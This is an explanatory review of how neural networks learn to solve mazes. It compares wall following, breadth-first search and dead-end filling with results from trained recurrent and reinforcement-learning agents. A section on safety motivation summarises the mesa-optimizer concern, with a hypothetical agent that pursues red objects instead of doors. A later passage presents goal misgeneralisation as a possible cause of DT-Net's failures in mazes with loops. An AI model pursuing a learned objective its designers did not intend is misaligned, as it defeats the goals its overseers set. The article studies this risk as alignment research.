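# Learned search in new mazes: how well it generalises and what success shows about internal planning

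## The maze task and what counts as search

Solving a maze means finding a route from its start to its exit. Programmers have had reliable procedures for this since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs score well. Although nobody writes a maze-solving procedure into these networks, they often find the exit in mazes that were absent from training, and a few do so in mazes many times larger than any training example.

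One possible explanation is *learned search*. Search means generating possible moves or routes, checking them against a goal and keeping the good ones. In learned search, a network acquires this ability through training, without its designers supplying a search procedure. A network could also succeed by following walls, heading for a particular corner or ruling out dead ends one at a time. Some of these methods work well in many new mazes, so a high success rate alone does not show which method a network uses.

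Mazes are convenient for studying learned search because a program can generate as many new ones as an experiment needs, compute the right answer to each, and change one property at a time. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents software for this purpose, which lets the experimenter choose the algorithm that builds the mazes, its settings, and filters such as a minimum path length.

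### Mazes as graphs

A graph, in mathematics, is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. To turn a maze into a graph, one makes each cell a node and draws an edge between two neighbouring cells wherever no wall stands between them. The look of the maze drops out, and only its layout remains, that is, the arrangement of walls and corridors. Here is a maze of ten cells, with the start at A and the exit at J:

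```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J
```

This grid has thirteen pairs of adjacent cells. Nine pairs have an open passage between them, and four are separated by walls (B–G, C–D, C–H and E–J). The maze is a *tree*, which means it has no loops and exactly one path joins any two cells.

Because only one path connects A to J, a walker that reaches J without turning back must have taken the shortest path. Without turning back, it could revisit a cell only by following a loop, and a tree maze has none. A wrong choice at a fork, such as the ones at A and I, leads to a dead end rather than a longer route to J. A report that a network finds "shortest paths" in tree mazes therefore shows only that the network reaches the exit without backtracking.

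Removing the wall between E and J joins I, D, E and J in a loop. Two routes then lead from A to J without backtracking. One takes five steps, through F, G, H and I. The other takes seven, following the same path to I and then going through D and E. A solver can therefore reach J without taking the shortest route.

Most of the mazes in this research begin as trees, with no loops. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, start from a square grid with all its walls in place and run a randomised depth-first search. The algorithm moves between neighbouring cells, removing the wall between them, and backs up when every neighbour has been visited, until it has reached every cell. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add a setting for *percolation*, which opens each remaining wall with probability *p*. At *p* = 0 the maze stays a tree,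 and every extra opening creates a loop. A tree maze on an *m* × *m* grid has (*m* − 1)² walls between neighbouring cells, so percolation opens an average of *p*(*m* − 1)² walls. For a five-by-five grid and *p* = 0.1, that is an average of 1.6 out of 16 walls.

Maze sizes can mislead because sources measure them differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues count the squares between cells as well as the cells, so a "9 × 9" maze in their dataset has only five cells on each side. In their library, Ivanitskiy and colleagues count only the cells.

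### Breadth-first search

The standard example of search in a maze is *breadth-first search*, which the mathematician Edward Moore presented in 1957 as a way to find shortest paths. Estrin describes it in *Maze Structure and Information Retrieval* as tagging cells with numbers and then tracing the numbers back. In the tree maze above, it runs as follows.

1. A gets the tag 0.
2. The untagged neighbours of A, which are B and F, get the tag 1.
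3. C, next to B, and G, next to F, get the tag 2.
4. C is a dead end and contributes nothing further. H, next to G, gets the tag 3.
5. I gets the tag 4.
6. D and J get the tag 5. J is the exit, so the tagging stops, and E never receives a tag.

The tag on J is the length of the shortest route. To recover the route, the procedure starts at J and repeatedly steps to a neighbour with a smaller tag: I, H, G, F, A.

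The method works equally well in mazes with loops. If the wall between E and J is missing, J still gets its tag from I, because the route through D and E is longer and has not reached J yet. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Uninformed Search Strategies*, state that breadth-first search finds a solution if one exists, and that this solution has the fewest possible steps. They call the method "uninformed" because the order in which it examines routes does not depend on where the goal lies. In the example, it tags B and C, which lead nowhere, just as it tags F and G.

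Each cell gets at most one tag, so the total work grows with the number of cells, while the number of rounds grows with the length of the route. If a network has learned a similar method, it should need more computing steps for longer routes, which researchers can test.

### Three tasks with one name

Researchers use "maze solving" for at least three different tasks, and a result on one may not carry over to another.

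In *path drawing*, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and returns a picture of the route, without moving through the maze. Schwarzschild and colleagues mark the start in red and the end in green, and the network must label every pixel as on or off the shortest path. Swapping start and end leaves the correct answer unchanged, since the route looks the same in both directions. In a text version, Ivanitskiy and colleagues write the maze as a shuffled list of connected cells. The network then writes out the route cell by cell, so it must commit to a choice at each fork before it has written the rest.

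In *full-view navigation*, the network still receives the whole maze at every step, but it outputs only the next move. A program carries out the move and returns the new situation. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has the same form. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for internal plans.

In *first-person navigation*, the network receives only the view from where it stands. It starts without the layout, and two corridors may look identical. Breadth-first search is of little direct use here, because to tag C and G in the same round, an agent would have to walk from A through B to C, return to A, and then go through F to G. The agent has to explore, and it needs some memory of where it has been.

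The three tasks also differ in how much error they allow. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) counts a drawn path as correct only if it is valid and of minimal length, so one gap in the line means failure. An agent that moves can walk into a dead end, turn round and still reach the exit before time runs out, so its success may be due as much to persistence as to planning ahead.

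### Unseen mazes and different kinds of maze

An *unseen* maze is a layout that was absent from training but comes from the same generator. Success on unseen mazes rules out simple memorisation. A five-by-five grid allows 557,568,000 different tree mazes, not counting the choice of start and exit, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that exact duplicates hardly ever occur, even in large datasets.

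However, a generator has regularities of its own, and a test on unseen mazes leaves them all in place. In the original mazes of Schwarzschild and colleagues, as Knutson and colleagues point out, the start cell always has exactly one open neighbour. A network could come to rely on this without any effect on its score. To find out, one needs *out-of-distribution* mazes, which differ from the training mazes in kind. They can differ in several ways:

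- Size. Larger mazes have longer routes and usually more forks. Knutson and colleagues tested networks on mazes from 9 × 9, the training size, up to 99 × 99.
- Loops. Percolation above zero creates alternative routes, so a method that relies on there being one path may fail.
- Start position. The start may lie at a junction instead of a dead end.
- Goal position. If the exit was always in the same region during training, a network may have learned to go to that region.
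- Wall style. New colours or textures leave the graph untouched, so a drop in performance points to a problem with reading the picture rather than with finding the route.
- Generator. Two algorithms can both produce tree mazes of the same size that differ in character. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a work on visual reasoning, lists the average length of paths and the amount of branching among the differences.

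Mazes of the same size can also differ in difficulty. *Chain-of-Sketch* kept the size fixed and trained on easier mazes, in which the region reachable from the start was smaller than in the test mazes.

Success with one of these changes does not imply success with another. The networks that Knutson and colleagues examined handled much larger mazes, but did worse when the start had several open neighbours or the maze contained loops. A claim that a network generalises to new mazes is therefore incomplete without saying which property was new.

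### How networks learn the task

In *supervised training*, each training maze comes with its correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that answer and the network's output. This is the usual approach to path drawing. Schwarzschild and colleagues produce their answers with breadth-first search, but the network receives only the finished routes, not the tags. In *reinforcement learning*, the network isn't given correct answers. It acts and receives a reward for results such as reaching the exit, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This produces a *policy*, a function from what the agent observes and remembers to its next action.

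Reinforcement learning agents come in two broad types. A *model-based* agent has an explicit model of its environment, which it uses to predict the results of possible actions and choose between them. A *model-free* agent has no explicit model and learns its policy directly from experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero is model-based because its designers gave it the rules of the game and a tree search to run over them. Its successor MuZero learns its model, but its designers still supplied the search, so both programs use *built-in* search.

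Whether a model-free agent can plan depends partly on how planning is defined. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a text on the neuroscience of decision-making, defines planning as requiring an explicit causal model, which excludes model-free agents. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free agent that solved considerably more Sokoban puzzles when it had extra computing time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. The label "model-free" describes what the designers put into an agent, so it doesn't rule out planning learned in training.

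### Planning and heuristics

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning suits this situation. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. The definition covers planning at the moment of decision but excludes *background planning*, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy and may later act without looking ahead.

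This is close to older definitions. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences somehow. That seems reasonable for the study of learned search, since requiring an explicit model would rule out all model-free networks before anyone had examined their internals.

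An agent that follows a stored route does not meet the conditions, because it has a sequence of actions but evaluates nothing. A network that carries information about a route fails the third condition if that information has no effect on its moves.

A *heuristic*, by contrast, is a rule that picks good moves without comparing the consequences of alternatives. In the ten-cell tree maze, one such rule is "go down if possible, otherwise go right". From A it leads down to F and then right through G, H and I to J, which is the shortest route to the exit. A planning agent at A would predict that the route through B ends at C and the route through F reaches J, and so move to F. Both agents make the same moves. If the exit is at E instead, the rule still leads to J, now a dead end, while the planner goes up from I and reaches E through D.

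The boundary between search and learned shortcuts is less sharp than this example suggests. Many search procedures use a heuristic to decide which routes to examine first, and a network might well search over whole corridors between forks rather than single cells. Such a network would combine search with learned shortcuts. For some networks, it may be more useful to ask how much they compare the consequences of different routes than whether they search at all.

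### Why safety researchers took up the question

Interest in learned search goes beyond mazes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Training procedures are optimizers because they search through possible weights. The networks they produce usually are not, but a network could be one if, for example, it ran its own planning algorithm. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

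The concern is that a mesa-optimizer would have its own objective, which the programmers did not specify. Training selects for good results on the training examples, and more than one objective can produce them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger later proposed a similar experiment with a green arrow at the exit.

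Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the search took place when a human designed it. A network that always reaches the exit could in principle also run no search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If it is not necessary, a network that runs entirely on heuristics could also pursue the wrong goal with considerable skill.

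## Exploring an unseen maze from a first-person view

An agent can find the exit of an unfamiliar maze without planning a route or remembering where it has been. In any tree maze, following one wall is enough. A network that learns this kind of rule from first-person training will do well in unseen mazes without ever comparing routes.

### Wall following

A walker that follows the left-hand wall applies the same rule in every cell. It turns left if there is an opening on its left. If not, it goes straight on, or failing that turns right, and in a dead end it turns back. Here again is the ten-cell tree maze from the previous section, with the start at A and the exit at J:

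```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J
```

1. The walker starts at A, facing B. It has a wall on its left, so it goes straight on through B to C.
2. C is a dead end. The walker turns round and goes back to A.
3. The opening on its left now leads down to F. From there it goes through G and H to I.
4. At I, the opening on its left leads up to D and on to E, another dead end. It turns round and comes back to I.
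5. Since it enters I from above this time, J is on its left, and it moves there.

The walk takes 13 moves, while the shortest route takes five. If the walker had kept its right hand on the wall, it would have turned down to F at once and taken the shortest route, but nothing it can see at A shows which hand is better.

The rule always succeeds in a tree maze because it eventually takes the walker through every cell. A tree maze has no loops, so the only way out of a branch is the passage that led into it. The same is true of every smaller branch inside it, down to the dead ends, where the walker turns round. The walker therefore visits all of each branch before leaving it and taking the next opening.

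This also limits the number of moves. A tree maze with *n* cells has *n* − 1 passages, and a complete tour uses each passage once in each direction, which makes 2(*n* − 1) moves, or 18 for ten cells. A walker that stops at an exit *d* steps from the start needs at most 2(*n* − 1) − *d* moves, because it crosses each passage on the direct route only once. In the example, the maximum is 18 − 5 = 13 moves, and the left-hand walker took all 13 because it visited both dead ends before the exit.

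A program can get through an unseen maze without learning. Microsoft's old 3D Maze screensaver generated a new maze each time and solved it with the right-hand rule, which worked because its mazes had no loops.

Loops can defeat the rule. In the following maze, eight cells form a ring around the exit at X, which opens only onto T:

```
P---Q---R
|       |
S   X---T
|       |
U---V---W
```

A walker going clockwise round the loop with its left hand on the outer wall will keep passing T and never enter X. The loop separates the walls around X from the outer boundary, so a hand on the boundary never touches them. With its right hand on the inner wall, the walker would enter X on reaching T. Some loops don't cause this problem. For example, removing the wall between E and J from the ten-cell maze creates a loop, but the left-hand walker reaches J through D and E after 11 moves.

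Experimenters can use this weakness to test whether a network relies on wall following. One that does should fail more often once percolation adds loops, especially if the exit lies in the interior. Such failures would not prove wall following, though, because loops cause trouble for other methods too.

A walker can cope with loops without planning if it keeps a record of the places it has visited. In Trémaux's nineteenth-century algorithm, the walker marks the passages it uses and turns back whenever a new passage leads to a place it has already visited. It walks each passage at most twice and always finds the exit, though not necessarily by the shortest route.

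### Exploration habits in trained agents

Some trained agents also reach the goal without memory. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train several agents in three-dimensional mazes, including one with no memory, whose actions depended only on the current image. In a small maze whose layout and goal never changed, the best agent of this type reached the goal in all 100 test episodes. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the network may have stored a suitable reaction to each view in its weights, or that it may have learned to follow walls. Of these two strategies, only wall following would also help in a new maze.

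How well an exploration habit carries over depends on the training mazes. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trained one agent on randomised 2 × 2 mazes and another in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. On 2 × 2 mazes, the maze-trained agent succeeded 99% of the time and the arena-trained agent 64%. Their success rates were 78% and 70% on 3 × 3 mazes, 55% and 53% on scrambled mazes, and 41% and 39% on circular ones. Maze training lost nearly all of its advantage as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. The study compared only the best agent from each training set, so the two-point gaps mean little.

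### Finding the exit again

Reaching the exit once does not show whether an agent has learned anything about the maze, but an experimenter can test this by putting the agent back in the same maze and seeing whether it reaches the exit faster. The first trip requires *exploration*, but on later trips the agent can use information from earlier ones, here called *exploitation*. A wall follower is no faster on a second trip unless it happens to start in a better place.

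Each time an agent reached the goal, Mirowski and colleagues moved it to a random place in the same maze, and it had to find the goal again, until time ran out. In a simple maze shaped like the letter I, the memoryless agent took 9.3 seconds on average to find the goal and 9.0 seconds to return. A basic agent with memory took 15.3 seconds to find it but only 3.2 to return. In a larger maze, where the goal moved between episodes, even their highest-scoring agent took about as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time (15.0 seconds against 15.4).

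The layout stayed the same throughout training, so an agent could store it in its weights and only had to remember the goal's location in the current episode. Mirowski and colleagues expected newly generated mazes to strain their agents' memory more.

### The experiment of Dhiman and colleagues

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tried this with a simplified version of the same agent. At each step, the network receives the current image, its previous action and its previous reward. A recurrent layer serves as its memory by carrying information from one step to the next. The network then moves the agent forward or backward, or rotates it left or right. During training, the network also predicts the depth of the scene and whether the agent has returned to an earlier position, which speeds up learning.

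Dhiman and colleagues generated 1,100 mazes with a depth-first algorithm and kept 100 of them for testing. An episode lasts 1,200 steps, and the agent reappears in the maze whenever it reaches the goal. The goal is worth 10 points, and scattered apples worth one point each encourage exploration. They added a 0.2-point penalty for hitting a wall to keep agents from moving along the walls, which gave the agents a reason not to learn the crudest form of wall following.

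Two measures separate exploration from exploitation. The *latency ratio*, which comes from the earlier work by Mirowski and colleagues, divides the time of the first find by the average time of a return trip. If the agent reaches the goal *N* times in an episode, at steps t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N, then

```
latency ratio = t₁ / [(t_N − t₁) / (N − 1)]
```

Suppose an agent reaches the goal at steps 400, 600, 850 and 1,000. It took 400 steps to find the goal the first time, then 200, 250 and 150 steps to return to it, an average of 200. The latency ratio is 400/200 = 2, so the agent returned twice as fast as it first found the goal. A second agent that reaches the goal at steps 400, 800 and 1,200 has a ratio of 1. Both agents took 400 steps to find the goal the first time, but only the first agent shows any sign of having used what it saw.

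A ratio of 1 has another possible cause. If the goal was in the same place throughout training, even the first trip may be short, which leaves nothing to improve. The ratio also says nothing about how good the return routes are, since an agent can halve a very long first trip and still wander. Dhiman and colleagues therefore added *distance inefficiency*:

```
distance inefficiency = distance travelled on all return trips
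                        / sum of the shortest distances for those trips
```

A value of 1 means every return trip took the shortest route. The first trip does not count, because the agent still has to find the goal on that trip. The shortest distances are approximate because Dhiman and colleagues measured them in blocks on a plan of the maze.

An agent trained and tested on a single maze with a fixed goal took routes close to the shortest possible. When the goal moved between episodes, the average latency ratio was above 1, so agents returned to the goal faster than they first found it, though by routes longer than necessary.

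After training on 1,000 mazes, this advantage was gone. On the 100 unseen mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable use of map information. They describe this as a failure to transfer the ability to new mazes, but the latency ratio was also close to 1 on ten mazes from the agent's own training set. Training on many mazes seems to have produced an agent that explored familiar and unfamiliar mazes in much the same way.

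The rewards fit this explanation. Average reward on unseen mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed level at 500 and 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agent learned an average exploration strategy and that 100 mazes provided enough variety for this. Removing the apples or the random wall textures made no significant difference.

They also tested the agent on two very simple maps, each with two routes to the goal, where choosing at random would give the shorter route 50% of the time. On the Square map, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (± 12.8 points), usually setting off in whichever direction it happened to face. On the Goal map, which has a junction where the initial direction does not determine the choice, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (± 35.1 points).

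These two tests are weaker evidence than the latency ratios. The spread on the Goal map is so wide that the average is not very informative. Depth-first generators also normally produce tree mazes. If the training mazes were trees, the agent never had to choose between a long route and a short one, and both maps were a different kind of maze from any it had seen.

### Agents that shorten their routes

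More recent agents do improve within an episode. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent network on 10 × 10 grids in which each cell has about a 30% chance of being an obstacle. These grids are full of loops, so wall following would be unreliable. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 square around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its memory. Its first routes often include detours, which later routes cut out. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen layouts, and its final route scored 0.92 for optimality, where 1 is the shortest possible route.

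Both this agent and the one from 2018 have a recurrent memory, so the presence of memory cannot explain the difference. Several other things changed:

- Training score. Li and Liu scored each candidate network by the length of its last successful route, so training directly favoured networks that improved. The 2018 agent earned points for every visit to the goal, and also for apples.
- Number of mazes. Training used 200 fresh mazes in each generation, for about 8,000 generations. That makes 1.6 million mazes, compared with 1,000.
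- Training method. An evolutionary procedure tried 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network in each generation and moved the weights towards the more successful ones.
- Input. The agent receives a few grid squares, already labelled as free or blocked, instead of an image.
- Starting point. The start and goal stay the same on every trip through a maze. The 2018 agent reappeared at a random place and first had to work out where it was.

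All of these differ at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered most. The fixed starting point probably made the task much easier, since an agent that always makes the same trip can improve by remembering which moves worked.

Li and Liu show that the improvement depends on the contents of the memory. Normally the agent settled on a route after about 250 steps. When they copied in a memory state associated with an efficient route, it took about 50. When they randomised the relevant part of that state, it took about 250 again. The experiment does not settle whether the memory holds a map or something closer to a list of moves, which the later section on internal maps discusses.

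### What different kinds of memory are worth

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-built strategies, which helps to show how much each kind of memory can contribute. Every day, an agent has to find food on a 15 × 15 grid, seeing only the cells next to it. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, and about one in ten moves overnight. 2% of the agent's moves don't go where intended. The agents in the two table rows just before full knowledge switch to the least-visited neighbouring cell when their main strategy fails.

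| Strategy | What the agent remembers | Average steps to food |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | 1,965 |
| Random moves, no stepping back | Its last move | 536 |
| Go to the least-visited neighbour | Today's visits | 250 |
| Repeat yesterday's route | Yesterday's moves | 209 |
| Plan on a remembered map | Barriers and food seen in recent days | 80 |
| Full knowledge of the grid | – | 15.5 |

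Much of the gain comes without any planning. Not stepping back removes almost three quarters of the random walker's steps, and counting visits halves the remainder. An agent could therefore become much better at finding exits in new mazes by learning to avoid places it has just been.

Madani and colleagues also ran the strategies in grids that never changed and where every move went as intended. Over the last ten of 30 days, the agent that repeated its route averaged 28.7 steps, the planner 16.4, and an agent with full knowledge 16.0. Repeating a route could give a latency ratio well above 1 on the 2018 measures without any planning. The weakness is clear from the distances, because the route-repeating agent's trips were about 1.8 times as long as necessary, while the planner's were 2 to 3% too long.

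Planning on a map helps only while the map is reasonably accurate. Each stray move adds to the error in the agent's estimate of its position, so it records barriers in the wrong cells. With enough such errors, a simple agent that can smell the direction of the food does better than the planner, and larger grids make the problem worse. Without stray moves, the planner's advantage over that simple agent grows with distance, to more than thirtyfold. The 2018 agent may have had the same difficulty, since a map would have been of little use to it if it could not tell where it had reappeared.

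Memory can also improve exploration in trained agents. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) used a memory module whose weights change while the agent acts. They tested it in PointMaze, a navigation task that gives a reward only at the goal. The agent visited 45% of the accessible area and took an average of 195 steps to reach the goal or run out of time. An older agent based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, visited 33% and took 373 steps, and it covered the same ground in every episode. When they stopped the memory module's weights from changing, performance fell sharply. The agents were compared on repeated attempts at the same task, so the results are evidence of better exploration but not of transfer to new layouts.

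### Shortcuts without a planned route

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested a transformer trained to choose moves towards a goal using a record of earlier exploration. Each test used an open 5 × 5 grid with a new goal position and new sensory signals for every cell. Even when the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy. Repeating old moves cannot explain these shortcuts, because they passed through cells that the agent had never visited.

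The network's internals suggest that it isn't planning, although its behaviour looks like planning. To plan a path, it would need information about the cells between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan blocked its access to the records of those cells at the moment of decision, and it still chose correctly. They conclude that it works out where the cells lie relative to each other, computes the angle to the goal and moves in that direction. This gives the shortest route on an open grid, but in a maze the agent would soon run into a wall.

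In tree mazes, the same type of network learned a different method. Each position is either on the path from the root of the tree to the goal or off it, and from any position off the path the right move is to go back towards the root. Going back is correct at all but a handful of the 127 positions in the test maze. While reading the record, the network marks the memories that belong to the path, working outwards from the goal. When it has to move, it checks for a mark at its current position, follows the path if it finds one and otherwise goes back. It has therefore done part of a planner's work in advance, and choosing a move takes little more than looking up the result.

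## Local rules repeated across the whole maze

A network that receives a picture of the whole maze does not have to explore it, but it must combine information from distant parts of the picture, because a passage near the start may lead to a dead end hundreds of steps away. In some of the most successful maze solvers, every point in the picture updates its own state from the states of its immediate neighbours. All points use the same small rule, and the network repeats the update until only the route is left. Networks of this kind trained on mazes with five cells on each side have solved mazes with 101 cells on each side. Researchers have a fairly good idea of the rule that one of these networks uses.

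### One update, applied many times

These networks consist of *convolutions*. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter computes a new value for each pixel from the old values of that pixel and the eight around it. It uses the same weights at every position, so the network can process a picture of any size.

In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights. A *weight-tied recurrent network* has one block of layers and applies it again and again. For a maze picture x and m repetitions, it computes

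```
u₀ = p(x)              encode the picture as an internal state
uⱼ = r(uⱼ₋₁, x)        apply the same block r, for j = 1, 2, ..., m
output = h(uₘ)         turn the last state into a drawing of the route
```

Each pass through the block is an *iteration*. An experimenter can raise m after training, which gives the network more *test-time computation* (computing steps on a problem after training) without adding weights.

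The first networks of this design learned from 9 × 9 mazes and could solve 13 × 13 mazes, but their drawings deteriorated if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original picture into the block at every iteration (the x in the second line above), so that errors building up in the state could not erase the problem. They also changed the training so that the network first ran for a random number of iterations, then had to reach the right answer from there in another random number of iterations, at most 30 in total. Because the network cannot rely on being at a particular iteration, it has to learn an update that brings almost any state closer to the answer.

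With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average. They solved 83% without the new training method, and every network failed without repeated access to the picture. On 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, the networks solved 74 perfectly and got a single pixel wrong in another 20.

### How far information travels

After one 3 × 3 convolution, the value of a pixel depends only on pixels at most one step away. After *k* convolutions, it depends only on pixels at most *k* steps away, whatever the weights are. The block that Bansal and colleagues used contains five convolutions, so information moves at most five pixels per iteration. In their pictures, each square of the maze is about two pixels wide and neighbouring cells are two squares, or about four pixels, apart. Information therefore moves at most little more than one cell per iteration.

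A method that passes information along the corridors has to follow every bend, so the straight-line distance is only a minimum for the number of steps it needs. *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (2018) describes a hand-built network that works this way. Each layer switches on the open squares next to those already on, so activity spreads from the starting point. In the worst case, the connecting path winds through the whole grid, so the number of layers needed grows with the number of squares rather than the width of the grid.

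The difference becomes large in big mazes. A 9 × 9 maze has 25 cells, so its longest possible route has 24 steps. A 99 × 99 maze has 2,500 cells, so a route could take up to 2,499 steps. A network with a fixed number of layers that works this way must fail at some size, while a recurrent network can run for longer. The extra iterations help only if the rule still gives correct results after thousands of repetitions. A very simple rule does this in tree mazes.

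### Dead-end filling

*Dead-end filling* starts from the full maze and removes the cells that cannot be on the route. As *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues) describes it, each round discards every cell that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the exit. The procedure stops when a round removes no cells.

Here is the ten-cell tree maze again, with the start at A and the exit at J:

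```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J
```

1. C and E each have one neighbour, so the rule discards them. J also has only one, but it is the exit and stays.
2. B has lost C and now has only A as a neighbour. D has lost E and has only I. The rule discards both.
3. A now has one neighbour, but it is the start. F, G, H and I have two each, so the procedure stops.

What remains is the route:

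```
A
|
F---G---H---I---J
```

This always works in a tree maze. Every branch off the route ends in dead ends, and the rule shortens it from the tips until nothing is left. A cell on the route keeps its two neighbours along the route, so the rule never discards it.

Dead-end filling took two rounds here, while breadth-first search needed five to reach J. The number of rounds dead-end filling takes depends on the depth of the deepest side branch, not the length of the route. It therefore needs far fewer rounds than breadth-first search in a maze with a very long route and short side branches. Experimenters could use such mazes to distinguish networks that rely on one method from those that rely on the other.

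Removing the wall between E and J creates a loop:

```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |   |
F---G---H---I---J
```

The rule discards C and then B, as before. But E now has two neighbours, D and J, so it stays, and therefore D stays too. The procedure stops with this result:

```
A           D---E
|           |   |
F---G---H---I---J
```

The result contains both ways from I to J, and the rule cannot choose between them because it counts neighbours and does not measure route length. A loop far from the route also survives, since each of its cells always keeps at least two neighbours, and so does the corridor that connects the loop to the route.

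A single loop anywhere in the maze is therefore enough to make the drawing wrong. In a 9 × 9 maze, percolation can open any of 16 walls, each with probability *p*, so the maze stays free of loops with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁶. At *p* = 0.1, dead-end filling should solve about 19% of these mazes. A 99 × 99 maze has 2,401 such walls, so even at *p* = 0.001 only about 9% of mazes that size have no loops.

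### Two trained networks in larger mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested whether two existing networks had learned an algorithm, meaning a correct and interpretable procedure that scales to harder problems. DT-Net was the best maze solver from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net came from a separate 2022 project by Anil and colleagues. Both have about 780,000 weights and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. Each of these mazes was a tree with its start at a dead end.

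PI-Net is an *implicit network*. Its answer is a *fixed point*, a state that the block leaves unchanged:

```
u* = r(u*, x)
```

A numerical solver searches for such a state. During training, it sometimes started from zeros and sometimes from random values, to make the network more likely to reach the same answer from different starting states.

Knutson and colleagues first increased only the size of the mazes, testing 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. DT-Net solved every maze when given 3,000 iterations. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 × 59 but less accurate on larger mazes, and its results were the same with 3,000 iterations as with 1,000. Some of PI-Net's errors may be due to its solver. In an appendix, Knutson and colleagues report that PI-Net failed on all 49 × 49 mazes when a setting that controls the solver's memory was 40, which appears to be the original value.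 They raised it to 1,000 for their tests. At least for PI-Net, accuracy on large mazes therefore depends on both the learned rule and the procedure for running it.

Despite these results, DT-Net does not seem to have learned a general method for solving mazes, because two other changes to the mazes caused it to fail even at the training size.

### Loops and starts with several openings

Accuracy fell steeply for both networks as soon as percolation rose above zero. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not help, so the drop was not due to too little time for information to spread. Its wrong drawings still contained the loops, which dead-end filling would also leave in place.

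Knutson and colleagues therefore programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and levels of percolation. The two drawings were identical for 98.8% of the mazes. These matches are much more informative in mazes with loops than in tree mazes, where any correct solver produces the same drawing. A maze with loops has many possible wrong answers, and DT-Net nearly always drew the one that dead-end filling produces. PI-Net matched much less often, although its drawings usually looked like dead-end filling's output with some pieces missing.

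The other change was to let the start have several open neighbours. Both networks had solved every 9 × 9 maze with a dead-end start, but with this change DT-Net's accuracy at that size fell to 0.72 and PI-Net's to 0.94. The more open neighbours the start had, the lower the accuracy. Extra iterations did not help either, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes.

These failures are evidence against the claim that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. The algorithm never discards the start, so it works however many openings the start has. In the ten-cell maze, for example, A has two open neighbours, and dead-end filling still finds the route. A network that had learned the algorithm would do the same, but DT-Net failed on 28% of the 9 × 9 mazes in this test. Its learned method gives nearly the same results as dead-end filling when the start is a dead end. The start was a dead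 end in every training maze, so training never penalised DT-Net for failing when the start has more openings.

Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned an approximate form of dead-end filling. They also suggest that its failures in mazes with loops may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system applies its skill to an unintended goal. Removing the dead ends and drawing the shortest path give the same solution in every training maze.

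### The route as it forms

Two procedures can give the same final drawing and still work differently, so it helps to look at the steps in between. Adrià Garriga-Alonso did this in 2023 at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. He trained the network design of Bansal and colleagues on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output at each of 40 iterations. From the pictures, he inferred roughly this procedure:

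1. Find the obvious dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides.
2. Paint the start and exit positive and the dead ends negative.
3. At each iteration, spread both kinds of paint along the corridors.
4. At a junction, wait until paint has arrived through all passages but one. If all of it is negative, continue with negative paint. If some of it is positive, continue with positive.

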